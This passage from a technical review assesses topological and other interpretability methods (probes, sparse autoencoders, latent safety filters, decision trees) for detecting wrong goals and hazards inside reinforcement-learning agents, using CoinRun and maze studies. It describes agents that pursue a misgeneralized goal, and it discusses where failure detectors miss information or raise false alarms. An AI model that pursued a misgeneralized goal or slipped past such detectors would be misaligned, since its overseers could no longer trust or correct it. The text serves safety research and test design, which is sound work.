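for every function f. Bars, Mapper graphs, local dimension and linear probes are all computed from the embeddings. If the coin changes none of them, a thousand images with the coin and the same thousand without it give the same point cloud, and every measure of that cloud is the same.

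Topological measures are also poor at detecting small differences. If removing the coin moves each embedding by at most δ, then by the stability theorem each end of a bar moves by at most 2δ. Suppose embeddings are typically 10 apart and the coin shifts each of them by 0.1 in the same direction. The bars would barely change, but a linear probe could detect the coin perfectly if nothing else varied in that direction.

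If the policy receives the image only through the embedding h, and h is the same wherever the coin is, the agent can't be heading for the coin. To test this, it is enough to check whether h is equal for pairs of images that differ only in the coin's position.

### Did the network really discard the coin?

The help policy's behavior shows only that it did not use the coin. It had found a good strategy based on ledges, so a faint trace of the coin in the features would have helped it less. Trinh and colleagues did not train a probe to look for such a trace. But the policy that received images did learn to use the coin, so the coin was useful when it was easy to see. Most likely, the features contained little information about the coin, or held it in a form that was hard to extract.

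The difference between 6.1% and 13.4% doesn't establish that the features respond to the coin, because scenes with and without a coin also differ in their ledges and in how far the agent has travelled. Langosco and colleagues compared the value network's estimates for 950 images at different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. But each estimate is a single number, which can stay the same while the activations in earlier layers change.

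A larger follow-up supports the weaker claim that the information is hard to extract. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained help policies in 19 environments. In 15 of them, policies that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's hidden features or action scores. They conclude that agents trained to act alone don't acquire easily extractable information about their own uncertainty. Their version of CoinRun changes the levels' difficulty instead of the coin's position, so this isn't a replication of the original result.

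Other layers may also contain more information. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained linear probes on a maze agent to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position from 2,000 mazes with no cheese. They did not present the agent as having a wrong goal. The table gives the probes' F-scores.

| Layer | F-score |
|---|---|
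| Main convolutional layers | 99.9–100% |
| Fully connected layer | 68% |
| Action scores | 81% |
| Value estimate | 3% |

The probe's 68% on the fully connected layer is barely better than the 67% it would score by answering "cheese" every time. But the network computes its action scores from that layer, so any information in the scores must already have been there, and the probe failed to find it. An analyst who probed only that layer might wrongly conclude that the agent had discarded the cheese. A help policy or an anomaly detector could miss information in the same way.

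The layers where goals are easiest to detect vary between networks. In the maze agent, the cheese was easiest to detect in the convolutional layers. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the opposite trend in a six-layer transformer trained on recorded gridworld behaviour. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% of the time from roughly the middle onwards. The probes did worse on checkpoints trained for more than 100,000 steps.

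Some agents that learn the wrong goal still track the intended one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time and went to the corner in some of the other mazes. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were most active at the cheese's location. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, so this agent had a reason to track it, whereas the standard CoinRun agent had no such reason to track the coin.

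That difference fits a hypothesis from an earlier study of a CoinRun agent. *Understanding RL Vision* proposed that agents become easier to interpret as their training levels become more varied. Fixing the coin's position removes the variation most likely to make a network represent the coin separately from the wall.

### Why the training levels can't reveal the goal

Suppose a layer does represent the cheese, and the cheese was in the corner in every training maze. Embeddings from the last few steps of each run might form a tight cluster, but no bar or node would show whether the agent learned to seek the cheese or the corner.

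Two networks could compute the same activations for every training image but different ones for other images, so that in new mazes one agent goes to the cheese and the other to the corner. Their point clouds on the training images would be identical, so every topological measure of those point clouds would be the same for both networks.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce agents that match so exactly. Agents with different goals may well have different internal states on the training mazes, and a classifier might learn to recognise the differences. But the classifier would need examples of agents whose goals are known, and identifying those goals requires mazes where different goals lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour and often finds several that fit equally well.

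Armstrong and colleagues' proposed remedy, a proprietary method called ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 new CoinRun levels to produce two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The images had no label showing which goal was intended, but a person could choose the goal by looking at two of them. An agent given that choice got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals.

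An analyst therefore has to use layouts that separate the goals, as with attractors, and in those layouts behaviour alone may be enough to detect the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition of goal misgeneralization on constructed paths in a 20×20 gridworld, calculating the probability that the policy was goal-directed without using any activations. The probability was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

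Evidence from an agent's internal states could still explain why it failed. An agent that walks past the cheese may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and gone elsewhere. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that gaps between an agent's internal model and its real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. A person can directly read the rule that a small decision-tree policy follows, like the one in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, but a neural network needs some other test.

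### A proposed test: moving the goal around a ring

The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. An experimenter would put the agent in the centre of the 5×5 gridworld and place the goal in each of the 16 border cells in turn, keeping everything else the same, including the agent's memory and the time step. The experimenter would then pass the 16 images through the network without letting the agent move, and record the embeddings from one layer.

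In the true state space, the goal's positions form the same ring as before, with a loop that lasts from scale 1 to scale 4. If the embeddings preserve this arrangement, they should form a loop too. By the earlier argument, the loop must survive if the layer stretches or shrinks no distance by a factor of 2 or more. If the layer ignores the goal, all 16 embeddings are the same point and there is no loop.

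Most other encodings give no loop either. In the table, "one neuron each" means that exactly one neuron has activation 1 and the others have activation 0.

| What the layer encodes | Distinct embeddings | Largest distance | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal's two coordinates | 16 | 5.66 | 1 to 4 |
| The goal's cell, one neuron each | 16 | 1.41 | none |
| The goal's horizontal position only | 5 | 4 | none |
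| The best first move, one neuron each | 4 | 1.41 | none |
| Nothing about the goal | 1 | 0 | none |

With one neuron for each cell, the layer records the goal's position perfectly, but every pair of embeddings is the same distance apart. All the edges and triangles appear at once, so no loop forms. The same happens in the raw images if the goal is a single coloured square on a uniform background, because any two images differ in exactly two cells. A layer that encodes only the best first move produces no loop either, even though the agent may be competently heading for the goal.

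A loop would therefore be good evidence that a layer encodes the goal's position, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The largest distance between embeddings is a better basic check, since it is zero only if the layer ignores the goal. A linear probe could also recover the position from either of the encodings with 16 distinct embeddings. But with only 16 examples and hundreds of neurons, a probe can fit almost any labels, so the analyst would have to repeat the procedure with the agent in other cells and test the probe on those. Detecting a loop requires no fitting, and a loop also shows that neighbouring goal positions have neighbouring embeddings.

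The test would need controls. One is an untrained convolutional network, which might produce a loop because its overlapping filters respond similarly to neighbouring cells. Another is an irrelevant object moved around the same ring, which would show whether a loop is specific to the goal. Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze agents would be good subjects because each trained with the cheese in a corner region of a different size, from a single square to 15×15. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have already done something similar with behaviour, testing agents on 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position and mapping the return for each.

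Even a clear loop wouldn't show that the agent pursues the goal. The simplest check is to read the agent's action probabilities for the same 16 images. An agent that seeks the goal should favor going up when the goal is at the top and down when it is at the bottom, while one that seeks the top right corner should favor the same action every time. If the embeddings trace a loop but the action never changes, the agent encodes the goal's position but doesn't use it to choose actions.

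Mini and colleagues also replaced the activations of the 11 cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the point where the routes diverged changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value could send the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The channels therefore influenced the policy, but the agent sometimes ignored the artificial location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

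The agent's choice of goal depended partly on distance. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, the team predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The same network could track the cheese and pursue either goal, so a loop in its embeddings wouldn't show which goal the agent would pursue in a particular maze.

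## How do topological measures compare with other probes?

Researchers already have several ways to check an agent's internal states for signs of danger or a wrong goal, and most are simpler than topology. A topological measure is worth computing only if it detects something the other methods miss, or detects the same things with less information.

The table compares the main options. A causal test here means changing something the method has identified and checking whether the agent acts differently.

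| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it judges | Causal test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology | Many embeddings and a distance | Bars | A whole cloud | Not directly | Grows steeply with the number of points |
| Mapper | Many embeddings, a lens, clustering settings | A graph | A whole cloud | Not directly | Choosing and checking the settings |
| Local dimension | Many embeddings and a distance | A number | One state | Not directly | Finding neighbours |
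| Linear probe | Labelled states | A prediction and a direction | One state | Yes, by editing along the direction | Labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Very many embeddings | A few active features | One state | Yes, by switching a feature on or off | Training it and interpreting the features |
| Clustering | Embeddings and usually a number of clusters | A group | One state | Only crudely | Interpreting the groups |
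| Representation similarity | The same states in two networks | A score | Two layers or networks | No | Low |
| Latent safety filter | Recorded actions and labelled failures | A safety value and a safer action | One state and a proposed action | Changes actions, not activations | Training a world model |
| Decision-tree policy | An agent trained as a tree | Readable rules | A whole policy | Yes, by editing a rule | Weaker performance on some tasks |

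The main practical advantage of the topological methods in the table is that they need neither labels nor a record of the agent's actions. Morse graphs, as in *MORALS*, need both, but they can assess a single starting state.

### Probes that lead to experiments

A linear probe takes little compute to train once someone has labelled the states. An experimenter can also add the direction the probe finds to the agent's activations and watch what the agent does.

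*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The probes predicted from the agent's activations which way it would move and which way it would push the boxes. The researchers then used the probes' directions to make the agent form and carry out a different plan. In the third layer, these edits succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Edits based on random probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively, so the effect didn't come from merely disturbing the network. The gap was smallest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe-based edits succeeded 56.2% of the time and the random ones 31.5%.

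Whether an edit to the network shows a causal effect can depend on how the edit is made. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that those tests used simple levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. On hard levels, it found causal effects only with a more precise edit than adding the probe's direction.

Sokoban has hazards that resemble real ones, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. A probe that decodes the agent's next push could warn of such a mistake before the agent makes it. Persistent homology offers nothing comparable, because each bar gives only the two scales at which a topological feature appears and disappears, not a vector that can be added to an embedding.

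Probes find only properties that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by learning features without labels, and researchers have begun to apply them to agents. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies robot policies that act on a camera image and a written instruction. It explains that such a policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several coordinates.

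*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the method to 500 runs of robot policies to find out whether the activations and features contain information about success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. The team trained it on all 500 runs, so a test on new runs would be needed to show that the features generalise.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that learn the rules of a game about placing shapes in buckets. Its autoencoder must also predict the agent's action scores, which favours features that matter for decisions. The team judges a feature by its precision, which is how often a chosen concept is present when the feature is active. Precision can mislead when the concept is common. If the agent picks a square in 80% of its decisions, a feature that activates at random will have a precision of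 about 80% for "picks a square".

Agent failures may not correspond to any single sparse-autoencoder feature. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recorded the activations of language-model agents, including some that handled requests from airline and shop customers. They trained 18 sparse autoencoders and found almost no features that were active in failing steps but not in successful ones. In the customer-service task, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The distance of the whole activation vector from the average successful one had an AUROC of 0.80. However, the autoencoders were trained only on successful runs, so they had no examples of failure from which to learn a failure-specific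 feature.

### Clusters in Procgen agents

Clustering is the closest of these methods to topology, because H0 also describes how points group together. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied PPO agents in CoinRun and three other Procgen games. They added a small network that maps the agent's hidden features to two dimensions while keeping similar states close together. Eight reference points divide the plane into clusters. The network and reference points train alongside the agent, and the policy receives the index of the current state's cluster.

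Some clusters showed which cues the agent used. In Ninja, the agent has to reach a mushroom at the far right. Its states entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the agent paced on a ledge with no mushroom in view, and its states stayed in that cluster. This resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin. In Jumper, erasing a carrot from an image left the state in the same cluster, which suggests that the agent was following the on-screen radar. But this is weak evidence that the features ignore the carrot, because with only eight clusters, the features can change slightly without the state changing cluster.

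Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and mostly agreed that each cluster showed a consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. However, they saw no randomly grouped clips for comparison. Consecutive states fell in different clusters much less often in trained networks than in untrained ones in FruitBot (11% versus 28%) and Jumper (22% versus 58%), but equally often in Ninja (27%).

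The added parts may also have created some of the structure. When Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun, they saw no clear clusters. Their method always returns eight clusters, even if the features form one continuous cloud. H0 could help, because its bars would show whether gaps separate the clusters.

Manifold learning fits a low-dimensional curved surface to the embeddings. Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in deep RL agents*, applied it to agents that had to accumulate evidence while moving along a virtual track, a task that neuroscientists had given to mice. The agents' activity lay on a low-dimensional surface whose directions matched the variables that mattered for the task. This is good evidence that agents' embeddings can have an orderly shape, but the study did not examine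 how agents fail.

### Predicting unavoidable failure

The strongest alternative for detecting hazards is the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which uses a separate world model to predict how each action changes a latent state. People label the observations in which harm has occurred, and a classifier learns to recognise them from their latent states. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the safety value V described earlier, which is negative where failure has become unavoidable. If the robot's next action would lead to a state whose value is too low, the filter substitutes the action it rates safest.

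The team first tested the filter on a simulated car with a round obstacle in the middle of its arena, where they could calculate the right answers. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It recognised 98.6% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the safe ones. Its published F1 score is 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a version that used the true state, with safe states as the positive class. With unsafe states as the positive class, the filter's score is 0.95. The filter avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could stay safe, and the true-state version did so from 246.

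A hole in the car's visited positions could also mark this obstacle, but it wouldn't mark the states in which a crash is already unavoidable. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car driving straight at the obstacle's centre can no longer avoid a crash once it is within about half a metre of the edge. A car in the same position but facing the other way is safe.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier detected failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. A competing method that estimated the risk of failure reduced toppling to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

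On a real robot arm, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. A well-trained policy spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter wasn't just stopping the arm from moving.

These results required examples of the harm, including 150 recorded runs in which Skittles spilled. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. When the team left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated states that needed a right turn as unsafe. The filter also has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong.

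### When the latent state omits the danger

A later study, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), found a more basic weakness. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 17 of 20 with only the ordinary camera, because the images revealed little about temperature.

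Kim and colleagues diagnosed the problem with linear probes trained to tell whether the wax was too hot. They estimated that the probe removed 22% of the uncertainty for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one. Plain accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, because the ordinary camera's probe was right 87% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

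But the filter didn't always fail when the probe score was low. The team trained another world model that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones too. The probe score stayed low, at 15%, yet the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk without learning to judge the temperature, since it acted earlier than necessary and at inconsistent temperatures.

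In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera images showed spills, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model had estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Adjusting the alarm threshold using 50 known spills reduced the spill rate to 14%, but the filter then blocked 82% of harmless pours with an empty bottle. With a model that also used a touch sensor, the spill rate was the same and the filter blocked only 40% of these pours.

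As with the CoinRun agent's features, a topological measure of these latent vectors couldn't recover what the encoder left out. Topology is also a poor way to discover the omission, because leaving out temperature creates no visible gap in the point cloud, so someone has to suspect that temperature matters and test for it.

### A policy that people can read

Decision trees avoid the problem of interpreting hidden activations. In the SYMPOL case study mentioned earlier, the goal and the lava were always in the same places. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that the tree learned to keep an empty space on the agent's left and not step onto lava, which made the agent follow the wall to the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree's rule had suggested it would. Policies without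 readable rules also got stuck. A new tree, retrained with random positions, had rules for recognising the goal and avoiding lava, and it solved the new layouts.

This is more direct evidence of a wrong goal than any topological study has produced, although it comes from one case study. It was possible because the trees were small, averaging about 50 nodes, and the agent received named objects in a 3×3 view. A rule about single pixels in a camera image would be much harder to interpret.

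The tree can also perform worse than a neural network. In a simulated lunar landing, its average score was −57, while a network scored 241. The alternative is to train a network and then extract a tree that imitates it, but the extracted tree may behave differently from the network. In the same task, extracted trees scored −150 or worse. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, one well-known extraction method produces trees with 1,000 nodes, which suit automated checking better than human readers.

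### Where topology could add something

Topology might help most when nobody knows what to label. If an agent's embeddings encode its heading as a perfect circle, a linear probe trained to predict the heading in degrees, from 0 to 360, would explain only 6/π², or 61%, of the variation, because the label jumps from 360 back to 0 while the circle continues smoothly. A linear probe for the sine and cosine of the heading would predict both perfectly, but someone would first have to suspect that the property was circular. A long H1 bar could suggest this without labels.

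Knowing the shape could also improve experiments. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network that encodes a car's position along a curve in its activation space. Moving the activations in a straight line between two positions took them through empty regions, where the network's output became garbled. Some lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position encoded there. Edits that follow the curve avoid both problems. Such a curve need not contain a loop, though, so manifold learning may be more useful here than persistent homology.

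A further possible use is to compare agents whose neurons don't correspond. Representation-similarity measures already do this in part. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the same states in two networks and subtracts the average embedding from each cloud. If X and Y are the resulting matrices, with one row per state, its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when one cloud is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

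CKA can miss whether a transformation maps different states to the same vector. For the ring of 16 border cells, shrinking the y-coordinates to a quarter of their length gives a CKA of 0.75 with the original, folding the left half onto the right gives 0.70, and projecting onto the x-axis gives 0.71. The scores are close, but shrinking keeps all 16 cells distinct, while folding leaves 9 distinct vectors and projecting leaves 5. Persistent homology doesn't separate the three cases well either, because the long bar disappears in all of them.

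The main advantage of bars over CKA is that the two clouds don't need to contain the same states. An analyst could compare agents trained in different games, where CKA would lack the matching rows it needs. But differences in the bars might then come from the games, or from where the agents went, instead of from what they learned.

Topological measures need no labeled examples of failure, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems because the distance from the average successful state needs none either. However, a measure similar to that distance did no better than random requests for help in CoinRun. Topological measures also depend on distances, and raw distances may have little to do with danger. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) wanted to let users show a robot an image of what to avoid. They found that the similarity between raw latent vectors was often a poor guide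 to how close a state was to the one in the image, so they trained an additional network, with supervision, to measure similarity better.

Topology adds little when labelled failures are available, when the task is to judge single states, or when a simple measure already works. Even the topological classifier that separated batches of language-model activations perfectly had no demonstrated advantage over linear classifiers. Computing the bars of one such batch also took about 37 seconds on a graphics processor, whereas Naagarajan and Streif could score a whole run in about a millisecond on one processor core.

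### One bad run in a thousand

A detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms in use, where harm is rarer. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 ends in harm, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 trajectories, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 90. It also raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

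For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.09% takes more than 3,000 harmless runs. The study of local dimension in the coin game recorded 250 runs, which could at best confirm a rate of 1.2%.

The stronger methods also produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. In the car experiment of Nakamura and colleagues, 22% of the states were unsafe, so about 91% of the filter's alarms were correct. With the same error rates and one unsafe state in 1,000, about 3.5% would be correct. In the customer-service task, if the false alarm rate is 10%, alarms would be correct 25% of the time when 5% of runs fail and 6% of the time when 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their detector to decide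 which runs people should review first.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Many are acceptable if an alarm only slows a robot arm briefly, but not if it calls a person.

### Designing a fair test

The customer-service agents also show how much a detector can gain from irrelevant patterns. Failing runs tended to be longer, and the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72. The activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.79, but this fell to 0.68 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length. Their detector gives each run the score of its most unusual step, and this maximum tends to rise with the number of steps even if no step is abnormal. When they kept only failures with no tool errors, the AUROC was 0.62.

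Finding the moment when a run goes wrong has a similar pitfall. In three sets of failures, always picking the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, because most of these agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they did. For failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, this rule was little better than chance. In a gridworld where lava ends the episode, the last step of a fatal run is always the one onto the lava, so a detector that flagged that step would be perfectly accurate but useless.

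A fair test of a topological hazard detector could use gridworlds with slippery floors, where an agent may be certain to slide into lava several steps before it gets there. These worlds are small enough for an experimenter to calculate V exactly and find the true point of no return. The test should meet the following conditions:

- Fit every detector on some agents and layouts, then test it on agents from other random seeds in new layouts. Find the neighbours of each test state only among the training runs, so that a state's score doesn't depend on what happened later in the same run.
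- Give every method the same number of states from the same layer, and ask each one the same question at every step: will this run end in harm?
- Replace the lava with a harmless wall in half the layouts, so that a detector of obstacles doesn't pass for a detector of danger.
- Include simple baselines, such as the mean distance from successful states, the local density, the rank of the recent embeddings and the number of steps so far. Count only the improvement over the best of these.
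- Shuffle each neuron's activations among states with the same outcome and time step. This preserves what each neuron reveals by itself but breaks the relationships between neurons. If the detector works equally well afterwards, it isn't using the shape of the cloud.
- Count agents, not states, as the independent observations. With one pair of agents per seed, a two-sided sign test needs at least six seeds to give a p-value below 0.05.

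The results should include the number of false alarms per 1,000 harmless runs and the warning time, measured back from the point of no return rather than from the harm. In the block-lifting example, V was below zero 14 steps before the blocks fell, but by then no action could have saved them. This is one reason for the filter to act before V reaches zero. In that task, it intervened whenever the predicted value fell to 0.4.
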